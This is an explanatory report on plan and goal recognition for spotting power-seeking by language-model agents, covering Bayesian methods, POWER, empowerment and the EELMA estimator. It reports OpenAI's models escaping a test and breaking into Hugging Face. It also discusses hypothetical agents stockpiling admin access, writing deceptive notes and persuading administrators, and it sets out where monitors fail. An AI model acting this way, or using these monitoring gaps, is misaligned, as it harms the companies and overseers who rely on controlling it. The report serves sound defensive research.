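# Recognizing an AI agent's power-seeking plans from its first actions

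## The problem of recognizing a plan before it is finished

Plan recognition is the task of working out an agent's goal and planned steps from some of the actions it has taken. An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment over several steps, such as a person in a kitchen or a robot in a warehouse. In most of what follows, the agent is a language model that runs commands and uses software tools. AI researchers have worked on plan recognition since the 1970s, at first to build programs that could follow a story or help a computer user. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) included intrusion detection, where the observed agent is an intruder, among its test problems.

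Companies now give language-model agents accounts, credentials and long stretches of unsupervised work. The narrower question here is whether plan recognition could show that such an agent is working toward resources, access or influence beyond what its task permits, before it obtains them. Agents have done this in at least one real case. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, while taking a test of hacking skill, had gained internet access that the test did not allow and had then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers.

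A small invented case will serve for the rest. An agent runs inside a company's account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers. An employee asks it for a data report. Suppose it could be after one of three things:

- "report": finish the report on the machine it already has.
- "migrate": finish the report on a larger machine that it may use.
- "stockpile": gain standing administrator access and spare machines, for later.

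The only revealing action in the log so far is the agent's request for an administrator credential, which would let it create machines and change who may use them.

A request for permission to start new machines is weak evidence of an agent's plan. An agent migrating work to a larger machine may well lack that permission and need to ask for it. An agent stockpiling computing resources would begin with the same request. Even an agent writing a report might make it, if it ran into an error message and asked for more than it needed, as people do. A week later, if the agent had spare machines running and a second administrator account, anyone could recognize the stockpiling, but recognizing it then would help very little.

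This problem predates language models. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, used the example of someone who gets a gun. Getting a gun is a step in both going hunting and robbing a bank, so a careful observer who has seen only that step can conclude only that the person is doing one or the other.

### The formal problem

Most of the work since about 2009 borrows its definitions from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "the data are on machine 1". An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In the notation of Ramírez and Geffner, taking action a in state s produces the state

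s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a)

provided that every precondition of a already holds in s. In a crude model of the cloud account, where the company grants every request, "request administrator credential" has the precondition "the agent has an account" and adds the fact "the agent holds an administrator credential". A *goal* is a set of facts that the agent is trying to make true. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each of them possible when its turn comes, that leads from the present state to one containing all those facts. Every action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum.

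A planner receives a goal and searches for a plan. A *recognizer*, the program or person watching the agent, receives part of a plan and searches for the goal. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, write the recognizer's problem as four items, ⟨Ξ, I, G, O⟩:

- Ξ is the domain model, which lists the possible actions and what each one does.
- I is the initial state.
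- G is the *goal list*, a finite set of candidate goals.
- O is the *observation sequence*, the actions that the recognizer has seen, in order.

The answer is either a ranking of the listed goals or a probability distribution over them. For the cloud agent, the list has three goals and the sequence has one observation.

Ramírez and Geffner show how such an answer changes as actions come in. They placed an agent at the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid, with six possible destinations, A to F, and let it take a somewhat roundabout path. Up to the third step, the most likely destinations were A, B and C. After the seventh, they were C and D. E, the agent's actual destination, became the single most likely only after the eleventh. The recognizer had made no error, since the early steps did fit other destinations better.

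*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identified 20 assumptions that the literature on this four-part problem makes, often without stating them. By default, the agent has a single goal, the goal never changes, and the agent and observer share the same model of the world. All three look doubtful for a language model with a cloud account. Suppose the model sets out to write the report, finds a credential, and only then starts to gather machines. Its goal has changed during the run, but a recognizer built on the default assumptions will search for a single goal that explains all of its actions.

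### Goals, plans and next actions

Researchers often use "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" interchangeably. Ramírez and Geffner's first paper on the subject, for example, had "plan recognition" in its title but was about recognizing goals, as Masters and Vered point out. The survey *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (2021) defines goal recognition as finding the goal that best explains the actions, and plan recognition as also finding the steps already taken and those still to come. Goal recognition may suit a user who needs a fast answer and doesn't need the details of the plan.

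An agent's plan reveals its goal, but many plans can lead to the same goal, so knowing the goal isn't enough to recognize power-seeking. An agent may want only to produce the report and still take over half the company's account to do it. On OpenAI's reading of the evidence, the models that broke into Hugging Face were similarly fixed on a narrow test. The goal list in the example separates "report" from "migrate", although both end in the same document, because the company also needs to know how the agent will produce it.

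What counts as a goal also depends on which level of the plan one looks at. A person leaves the house and walks down the street to get to the bakery, and goes to the bakery to get bread. Similarly, an agent may take several actions to obtain an administrator credential, then use the credential to do something else. A state that an agent seeks because it helps with a further goal is an *instrumental sub-goal*.

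Predicting an agent's next action is different from recognizing its plan. A program trained on thousands of logs might learn that agents with a new credential nearly always list the available machines next. It could predict this step correctly every time and still be unable to tell "migrate" from "stockpile", since both plans include it. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) also separates the two, since methods that predict actions for given situations do not predict what end those actions serve. Conversely, a monitor that recognizes the plan may still not know which of several permissible steps comes next. A good record at next-action prediction is therefore no evidence that a monitor would catch a bad plan.

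### Bayes' rule

When several goals survive the evidence, the recognizer has to weigh them, and the usual tool is Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal before any observation is its *prior*. The probability that an agent with that goal would act as observed is the *likelihood*. Multiply the two, and the result is proportional to the *posterior*, the probability of the goal once the observations are in:

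P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G stands for one goal on the list, and α is whatever number makes the posteriors add up to 1. Dividing the equation for one goal by the equation for another removes α and gives the odds form:

P(G₁ | O) / P(G₂ | O) = [P(O | G₁) / P(O | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

The new odds that an agent is stockpiling, and doesn't just need a larger machine, are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods of its action under the two explanations. A stockpiling agent would very probably request an administrator credential, but the request raises the odds only if an agent that needs a larger machine would make it less often. If both would always make it, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

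Suppose, in Kautz's example, that hunting trips outnumber bank robberies a thousand to one and that both always begin with getting a gun. Seeing someone get a gun then leaves the odds of robbery at 1 to 1,000. Now the same person goes to a bank. Every robber does that, but perhaps only one hunter in 200 does, to cash a check on the way to the woods. The bank visit is therefore 200 times as likely for a robber as for a hunter, which raises the odds of robbery to 1 to 5. Counterintuitively, hunting is still more likely. Kautz's own method uses logic instead of probability and selects the explanation with the fewest separate plans, so it infers robbery outright from the gun and the bank. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic method has a major advantage here, because it can account for some plans being more common than others to begin with.

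A one-in-six chance of robbery may still justify calling the police. That depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed robbery, which anyone using Bayes' rule has to judge separately.

Published methods mostly don't use this advantage. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) reports that virtually no approach uses real priors, and nearly all start with every goal equally likely. In the cloud account example, that would give "stockpile" a one-in-three chance before the agent had done anything. A better estimate would have to come from counting how often it was the goal in past runs, which come from older models.

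α creates another problem. As Kautz notes, a Bayesian analysis assumes that the hypotheses are disjoint and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true. If the agent's real goal is missing from the list, the posteriors will still add up to 1, so the probabilities of the listed goals will be too high, although the odds between any two of them can still be right.

### Prefixes, gaps and deadlines

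A company that logs everything its agent does has a *prefix*, the unbroken run of actions from the start up to now. Research on goal recognition mostly uses records that may have gaps. Gusmão and colleagues define an observation sequence as one that keeps the plan's actions in order but may omit any of them. If the full plan has m actions and the recognizer sees k of them, the *observability* is 100 · k/m percent. The makers of the benchmark they used took complete plans and kept each action with a probability equal to the target observability.

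A random 10 percent of a plan's actions is therefore seldom the first 10 percent. If two actions are drawn at random from a plan of twenty, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one comes from the second half. A recognizer tested on such records has often seen a late action, so its score at 10 percent observability is a poor guide to how it would do after only the first two steps, which is the situation on the cloud account.

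One advantage of a prefix is that, in an unbroken record, the absence of an action is evidence. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) gives the example of a space station operator who opens an access panel and starts a generator, which could be part of a plan to raise the power supply or a plan to make oxygen. As the operator takes other actions without starting the oxygen generator, the power plan becomes more and more likely. Similarly, if the agent on the cloud account gets its credential and then works for an hour without moving any data to a larger machine, "migrate" becomes less likely. This inference is weaker when the log has gaps, since the agent may have moved the data unseen.

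Logs can also contain actions that never took place. Masters and Vered recommend using the word "noise" only for these, not for clumsy behavior that did occur. The literature often blurs this distinction. For example, if an agent requests the wrong credential by mistake and the log records the request accurately, the request is a poor choice but not noise.

Offline recognition receives all its observations at once, while online recognition runs again as each new action comes in. A warning system has to work online, and it also has to recognize the plan early enough. An *alarm* comes before the agent reaches its goal, with time left to intervene, whereas a *diagnosis* comes afterward, when the record may contain the entire plan and most of the ambiguity has gone. For "stockpile", the time available for an alarm may be very short. If the harm lies in the access itself, the alarm has to come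 before the company grants the credential, which happens long before the last spare machine starts up.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report from OpenAI described several signs before the Hugging Face breach that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. Such signs are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. To judge how useful they are as warnings, one would also have to count how often they appeared in runs where no harm followed.

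### What the agent knows about its observer

In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished two kinds of plan recognition, and their terms are still used. In *keyhole* recognition the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In *intended* recognition the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer can follow what it is doing. Later writers added *deceptive* recognition, also called adversarial or obstructed, in which the agent hides its goal or pretends to pursue another.

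Nearly all the methods assume a keyhole setting, including fifteen of the sixteen approaches in Meneguzzi and Pereira's table. The other allows for an adversary. Masters and Vered caution that these labels describe what the observer believes about the agent, and that the observer may be wrong. They consider an observer naive if it always assumes a keyhole setting.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the setting. Suppose the cloud agent attaches a note to its request explaining that it needs a larger machine to finish the report. If the agent is cooperating, the note is nearly conclusive evidence for "migrate". It is still good evidence in the keyhole setting, because an agent that ignores its observers has little reason to write a false explanation. But a deceptive agent pursuing "stockpile" would write the same note, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the note does not change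 the odds.

A language-model agent may change settings during a task. It writes explanations for an employee to read, and it also runs commands that aren't meant for any reader. It could do either with a monitor in mind. A recognizer may therefore have to interpret an explanation and the commands that follow it under different assumptions, and trust the explanation less.

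## What makes a plan power-seeking

Before a company can search its agent's logs for "stockpile", it has to decide what would count as stockpiling. It could look for a type of action, such as spending computing credits that belong to another team. A program could find those actions by comparing the log with a record of who owns which credits, and would hardly need plan recognition. The company could also look for an instrumental sub-goal, such as standing access to an administrator account, which outlasts the task. An agent may gain that access through several steps that each look harmless, so the recognizer has to consider them together. Or the company may want to know the agent's motive, such as whether it wants control of the account for some later purpose.

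An agent's actions don't always show whether it wants control for later. It might spend another team's credits because the two teams' accounts have nearly the same name, or set up standing access because an employee wants a fresh report every Monday. An agent that does want control for later may do nothing about it for weeks if the chance of success looks poor.

Here, a *power-seeking plan* is one that includes a step of gaining or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task permits. The definition covers this sub-goal but not the agent's motive, because logs record only actions. The motive may also be ordinary, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently for a test score.

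The agent's request for an administrator credential is authorized if the company's rules let an agent on this task hold one, as they do in "migrate". The request is careless if it gives the agent more access than it should have, but the agent's plan would work with a narrower credential. In "stockpile", the request is power-seeking because the agent's next step is to create a second administrator account, which it couldn't do with a narrower credential.

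The company may still want an alarm for careless requests, since an intruder could steal the credential, but it shouldn't treat that alarm as evidence of a power-seeking plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith calls behavior *misaligned* if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI system loses money on the stock market through a bad guess while trying to do what its designers wanted, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behavior also need not involve seeking power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system that runs an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. This could do great harm, but it would become power-seeking only if the system also, for example, hacked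 into more computers to plan its deliveries or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

Carlsmith's report also lists examples that would suit a recognizer that looks for types of action. They include an AI breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies of itself, gaining unauthorized sources of information, and resisting retraining or shutdown. Each counts only where the designers did not intend it. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith adds that an AI system running a company couldn't avoid every kind of power-seeking and would need to avoid "just the unintended kinds".

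### Carlsmith's conditions

The same essay sets out what would have to be true of an AI system before it went "rogue", which means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways. Some of the conditions concern the way the system acts:

- It can search over possible plans, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out.
- The behavior in question actually comes from such planning. A language model may write a decent business plan without having picked its words for their consequences.
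- It sticks to the plan for long enough to complete it.
- A rogue plan is among those it considers. It may lack the understanding of the world to think of one, or the idea may just not come up, as many employees never consider embezzling.

To seek power, a system also has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful, but it wouldn't have time to break into them.

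Finally, going rogue has to look better to the system than its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks that arguments about AI risk often leave out this condition and show only that power would be useful to a system. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and on four attitudes: how content the system is with its best permitted option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it would mind failing.

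Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who has a 50 percent chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company, but would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values keeping her job at 0, having the money and living on the run at 100, and getting caught at −80. She also values the lying and stealing themselves at −30, whether or not she succeeds. (These values are invented, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that agents calculate so strictly.) Trying is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 − 30 = −20, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rose to 90 percent and her motives stayed the same, trying would be worth 90 − 8 − 30 = 52, and she would steal.

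These conditions mainly affect the recognizer's prior, which is how likely it considers each plan before the agent has done anything. An agent that has to deliver a report in ten minutes is less likely to stockpile than one that will manage the account for five years. Weak controls on the account also make "stockpile" more likely, because the attempt is more likely to succeed. Carlsmith judged in 2025 that existing agents already planned and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms, but was less sure that they considered rogue plans or had long enough time horizons.

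The conditions describe an agent that wants power as a means to something else. Carlsmith sets aside systems that value power for its own sake, for example because training rewarded them for gaining it. This report's definition of a power-seeking plan covers both kinds of system.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and gives a way to measure it. The measure doesn't depend on a list of suspicious actions, which would always leave some out.

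Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A goal is now a *reward function* R, which gives every state a number. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The *optimal value* V\*(s, γ) is the total that the best possible behavior would collect, starting from state s. Since an observer usually doesn't know the agent's goal, the measure averages over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

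POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

E stands for the average. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can move to one of two states, Wide or Narrow. From Wide it can reach any of three outcomes, and from Narrow it can reach only a fourth. Once it reaches an outcome, it stays there forever. Let the reward of each outcome be drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

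From Wide, the agent goes to the best of its three outcomes and collects that reward at every later step. The discounted total is the reward times γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ / (1 − γ). The factor in the formula cancels this, so the POWER of Wide is simply the expected value of the best of three random rewards. All three are below x with probability x³, so the expected best is

∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4

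From Narrow there is no choice to make, and the expected reward is 1/2.

If Wide and Narrow carry no reward themselves, the agent heads for the best of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond Wide, so the agent prefers Wide with probability 3/4. This probability happens to equal the POWER of Wide, but the two are different quantities. If Narrow led to two outcomes instead of one, the POWER of Wide would still be 3/4 and that of Narrow would be 2/3, but the agent would prefer Wide with probability 3/5.

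Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. Requesting an administrator credential would then seek more POWER than carrying on with the report, provided the request has a decent chance of success. This would be true even if the agent had permission to migrate, because POWER depends on what the agent is able to do next, not on what it is allowed to do. The company would still need its permission records to tell whether the agent was allowed to migrate.

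An agent wouldn't always choose the more powerful state. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. For most reward functions, the more powerful state is a detour. Similarly, an administrator credential that takes two days to arrive could be a detour for nearly every task on the cloud account. Turner and colleagues also prove that in certain environments most reward functions do favor keeping options open. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) disputes the use of this result in arguments about AI risk.

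POWER also depends heavily on the distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a goal that only being switched off would satisfy, the switched-off state has the most POWER. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, point out that power in this sense depends partly on what the observer knows. They distinguish it from control over resources that matter to people, and from being well placed to reach one fixed goal whatever happens. Someone taking a bus to the airport has more power in this last sense if they have money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down.

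A spare machine on the cloud account could be like the taxi money. An agent that cares only about the report might keep one running in case the first machine fails. If the task doesn't permit the spare, the plan is power-seeking by the definition above, even though the agent has no later goals in mind.

It may also help to compute POWER under two choices of D. An administrator credential would add almost no POWER if D covered only the reports employees usually ask for, but it would add a lot if D covered a broad range of goals. A large gap between the two figures would indicate access that is useful for many things but not for the assigned work, which is closer to what the company is worried about.

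Computing POWER for the cloud account requires a full model of the account and the best behavior for a huge number of goals. The result can also overstate what a real agent could do. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of lottery numbers wins the jackpot, but it would be odd to say that someone who doesn't know those numbers has the power to win it. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best behavior the agent knows about. In an environment with five outcomes and the same random rewards as before, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. Under this definition, a credential adds little to the POWER of an agent that doesn't know what it opens.

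### Empowerment

An older measure, *empowerment*, does without reward functions. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and later states, a term from the theory of communication. If the actions are the signal and the later state is the message received, the capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send:

Empowerment(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the agent's next n actions and S′ is the state n steps later. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state before the actions are known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

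Suppose the result of every action on the cloud account is certain. With its ordinary login, the agent can turn one machine on or off, which makes two possible states. With an administrator credential, it can turn three machines on or off, which makes eight. If it picks among the eight at random, someone who hasn't seen its actions would need three yes-or-no questions to learn the result, while someone who has seen them would need none. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 bits with the administrator credential, compared with log₂ 2 = 1 bit with the ordinary login. If a colleague switched the machines at random regardless of what the agent did, the same eight states could occur, but the agent's empowerment would be 0.

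Each doubling of the reachable states adds one bit. If the states in this example were permanent outcomes with random rewards like those above, POWER would instead rise from 2/3 with two outcomes to 8/9 with eight, and adding more outcomes could never raise it above 1.

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd. Empowerment can also miss an agent's control over intermediate states. In one example, two states have the same empowerment for every n, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. However, empowerment has a practical advantage for monitoring, because something close to it can be estimated from an agent's logs.

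### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* with a method they call EELMA. They propose it mainly as a measure of ability, on the theory that an agent with more control over its environment should do better at a wide range of tasks. They also suggest using it to screen for power-seeking.

EELMA estimates *effective* empowerment, which concerns the agent's actual choices instead of the best possible ones. For a single action a in state s, it is

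E(s, a) = average of log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s)]

where s\* is a state that the agent reaches some random number of steps later. The top of the fraction is the probability of that future after this action. The bottom is its probability given only the starting state, averaged over everything the agent tends to do there. Suppose an agent at a login page gets in one time in four, and typing the correct password always works. The correct password makes getting in four times as likely as usual, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

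In a game with few states, one can estimate these probabilities by counting. This fails with text, because "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words, and a web page may never appear twice in exactly the same form. EELMA therefore works as follows:

1. Collect many runs and cut them into triples. Each has an observation (the text the agent saw), the action it took and an observation from later in the same run.
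2. Turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. A pretrained language model does most of this, and a small trainable network then shrinks the result to 32 numbers. Texts that mean the same thing should end up with similar numbers.
3. Train two scores. One measures how well a later observation fits the earlier observation alone, and the other how well it fits the earlier observation and the action together. The training is contrastive, which means that the true later observation has to score higher than later observations from other runs.
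4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average over the later observations.

With enough training, the score with the action approaches log [P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\*)] and the score without it approaches log [P(o\* | o) / P(o\*)], where o and o\* are the earlier and later observations. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(o\*), the overall frequency of the later observation, and leaves approximately the logarithm in the definition. Some bias can remain when training uses a limited number of comparisons.

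Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of two games for which they could also calculate empowerment directly. In one, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in it. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks among three rods. EELMA's estimates ranked the states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical order. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still. When the researchers instead asked a language model to rate the states, with a definition of empowerment in the prompt, its figures were 10 to 25 times too high.

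The results with reworded observations are hard to reconcile. In the main comparison, EELMA's typical error stayed small, at 0.048 bits in the grid and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi, while counting did much worse. But according to an appendix, rewording cut the average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi to 0.025 bits, when the true figure was 0.295. Logs from a real company would also contain far more varied language than either game.

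### The login study

The experiment closest to the credential request used a copy of an online shop's administration site. Agents on this benchmark normally start logged in, but Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so an agent had to find a page with usernames and passwords and log in before doing its task. They describe the page as hidden, but the agent's instructions included the page's address.

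GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but in none of the 20 runs without that memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. In GPT-4o's runs with memory, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so negative scores reflect estimation error.

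Most of the evidence comes from the passwords. Valid passwords averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for usernames, which the agent types first, was 0.204 bits, but it could easily have been due to chance, partly because there were only 22 invalid entries. Song and colleagues suggest that a valid username gains the agent nothing if the password is wrong. These results are discouraging for early warning because the clearest signal came with the step that completed the login.

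### The score as an alarm

The study compared entries that worked with entries that didn't. A company would need to compare permitted logins with forbidden ones, but the experiment had no forbidden logins. The agent needed to log in to do its task, and its instructions gave the password's location, so every high score would have been a false alarm. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment "does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking".

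The score depends only on the situation and the action, so an agent with the goal "migrate" and an agent with the goal "stockpile" receive the same score for the same credential request. The score therefore can't change the odds between the two goals, even if the estimator becomes more accurate. It could help the company decide which log entries to check against its permission records, but any evidence about which goal the agent has would have to come from those records.

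A high empowerment score may not mean that the agent gained anything. Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of the discussion site Reddit, yet its empowerment was about as high as that of better models. In about 40 percent of its runs, it went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, and the variety of pages there inflated its score. An alarm would have been useful here because the agent had left its test environment, but it seems to have confused the real site with the copy. In a customer-service test, small models scored higher than large ones because they called tools that didn't exist and got many different error messages.

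Scores also differ between models for reasons unrelated to power-seeking. GPT-4o averaged 0.71 bits on the Reddit copy and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.42, though both models are now old. A threshold that suited GPT-4o-mini might produce constant false alarms with GPT-4o.

The score can also be low when it should be high. It compares an action with what the agent usually does in the same situation, so an action the agent always takes scores 0. In the password example, if the agent got in three times out of four, a correct password would score only about 0.4 bits, while a wrong password that locked the agent out for good would score 2. An agent that takes every credential it finds could therefore score low if it is compared with its own past runs.

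Some ways of gaining power are hard to detect. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence on what others believe and decide. If the cloud agent persuades an administrator over several friendly messages that it is reliable, the account doesn't change until the administrator grants it standing access. Keeping power can be just as hard to detect, because an agent that fails to return its credential after the task has taken no action to score.

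EELMA needs many past runs from the same kind of environment before it can score anything. Song and colleagues used 800 to 1,600 runs for each game. Most of the website copies came with about 180 tasks, so they had a language model write more goals to get enough runs. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since training took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

The score is also difficult to calculate for a live action, because it is an average over later observations, and there are none yet when the agent requests the credential. The company could wait a few steps, but by then the agent may have used the credential. The company could instead use later observations from past runs in which an agent made a similar request, but this assumes that the current agent will use the credential as the earlier ones did. If those agents all used it to write reports, the estimate would leave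 out what a stockpiling agent could do with the same access.

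## Recognition with a plan library or a planner

To tell "migrate" from "stockpile", a recognizer needs information about what plans for each goal look like. A designer can write the plans down in advance, in a *plan library*, or describe what each action does and have a planner generate the plans. Recognizers from before 2009 mostly use libraries.

### Matching actions to a library

In Goldman and colleagues' plan library, each goal has one or more methods, and each method has steps. An agent achieves a goal by completing every step of one method. In their space station example, the operator can increase the available power by generating more or using less. To use less, the operator opens an access panel and then shuts off two experiments, in either order.

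A library entry for "stockpile" might look like this:

- Gain administrator access in one of two ways:
  - request an administrator credential
  - search the shared files, open the right one, copy a stored password and log in with it
- After that, make the access last in one of two ways:
  - create a second administrator account
  - remove the expiry date from the existing access
- Also after gaining access, start two spare machines.

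The recognizer finds every place in the library where an observed action appears and works upward to the goals. The credential request appears under "stockpile" and under "migrate", where an agent can use the credential to create a larger machine for itself. It doesn't appear under "report", whose steps are loading the data, running the analysis and writing the report. If the agent then creates a second administrator account, only "stockpile" contains both actions.

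In 1986 Kautz and Allen defined the task as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that covers all the observed actions. After the space station operator opens the first panel and starts the generator, the answer is "more power or more oxygen". If the operator also checks the temperature, no single plan covers all three actions, so the smallest explanation has two plans. If the cloud agent requests the credential, creates the second account and loads the data, the smallest explanation is "stockpile" plus "report". This explanation is quite plausible, since an agent gathering machines would probably still write the report it was asked for.

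However, the method returns "migrate or stockpile" after the request alone. It has excluded "report", the most common goal by far, because the library doesn't include agents that ask for too much access after an error message. The designer could add that habit to the entry for "report", but many other habits would still be missing. Kautz distinguishes recognition problems by whether the observer knows the whole domain and whether the agent may attempt faulty plans. A company watching a language model can't assume that its library is complete or that the model's plans are free of faults.

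Vilain compared plan recognition to parsing in 1990. A goal corresponds to a sentence, a method to a rule of grammar and an action to a word. According to Goldman and colleagues, Vilain used the comparison to study how hard recognition is and didn't propose a parser as the solution. Grammar rules put their parts in a fixed order, so a method with eight steps that can come in any order would need 40,320 rules. A parser also processes one sentence at a time, but an agent that switches between the report and the spare machines produces something like two sentences with their words interleaved.

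Neither approach accounts for how common each plan is. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses rules to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts linked to it. A program then computes which plans are most probable. This method still favors explanations with fewer plans when all plans are equally common, but when two explanations have the same number of plans, it can also choose the more common one.

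Goldman and colleagues objected that such a network can't represent that the agent hasn't taken an action yet. It can only leave open whether the action occurred or represent it as never happening.

### Interleaved plans

Their own model starts from how an agent carries out plans:

1. The agent adopts one or more goals and chooses a method for each.
2. The actions that it could take next, because it has completed the steps before them, form its *pending set*.
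3. The agent picks one of these actions. That action leaves the set, and any action that it makes possible enters.
4. The agent repeats step 3 until it is done.

The recognizer uses this model to find the goals and methods that could have produced the observed actions. The designer has to supply the probability that the agent adopts each goal, chooses each method and picks each pending action.

Suppose the space station operator opens the first panel and then checks the temperature. In the version of the example where operators check the temperature only as part of a plan to raise it, the model assigns that plan a probability of 100 percent. It also assigns 66 percent to increasing the power and 66 percent to raising the oxygen level. These probabilities add up to more than 100 percent because an operator can have several goals at once. A recognizer of this kind could therefore assign high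 probabilities to both "report" and "stockpile".

The model also allows an agent to take an action for its own sake, as idle operators do when they glance at a gauge. This makes "report" a possible explanation of the credential request again. Context can also change the probabilities. A space station operator is more likely to want extra power before a spacewalk, and a cloud agent is more likely to want a larger machine just after an out-of-memory error.

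The pending set also makes it possible to quantify the evidence from a missing action. After the operator starts the first generator, power and oxygen each have a probability of 64 percent. Two temperature actions later, with the oxygen generator still off, power rises to 83 percent and oxygen falls to 31 percent.

These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to pick any pending action, which could be badly wrong for an agent that is stockpiling. Suppose an agent has its credential and is pursuing both "report" and "stockpile", with three actions pending: load the data, create the second account and start the first spare machine. If each is equally likely, the next action belongs to the report one time in three, and all three steps of the report come first only one time in 27. An agent with only the report left to do would take those steps first every time. Finishing the report first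 therefore lowers the estimated odds that the agent is stockpiling by a factor of 27, even though a stockpiling agent might do this simply because it finishes one job before starting another.

Goldman and colleagues suggest that an action could instead become more likely the longer it remains pending. Here, that would make the recognizer's estimated probability of a power-seeking plan fall even faster.

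They also distinguish the agent's actions from those of the system watching it. In one example, two plans begin with the same action, and each has a probability of 67 percent after it. If the agent then takes an action that belongs to only one of the plans, that plan's probability rises to 100 percent and the other's falls to 33 percent. If the watching system takes that action on the agent's behalf instead, both stay at 67 percent. On the cloud account, the extra machines might come from one of the company's own scripts, so the log has to record who started them.

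### A planner in place of the library

A plan library contains only the plans its designer thought of. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a planner. The designer describes the preconditions, effects and cost of every action and lists the possible goals. The recognizer keeps each goal for which at least one lowest-cost plan contains the observed actions in the order they occurred.

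In one of their examples, a robot has six lettered blocks and may be building a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". It lifts T off A, lifts R off E and later picks T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions from the starting position. The robot can still build "tray" in 14 actions that include those three, but the other words would take longer, so only "tray" remains a candidate.

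A designer who already has a good plan library can still use it with a planner. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, Ramírez and Geffner (2016) showed how to convert a library into a planning problem by adding facts that record which tasks the agent has started and finished. They set all action costs to zero so that the recognizer doesn't reject a library plan for its cost. The method also covers Vilain's parsing, because grammars are a special case of the libraries they convert.

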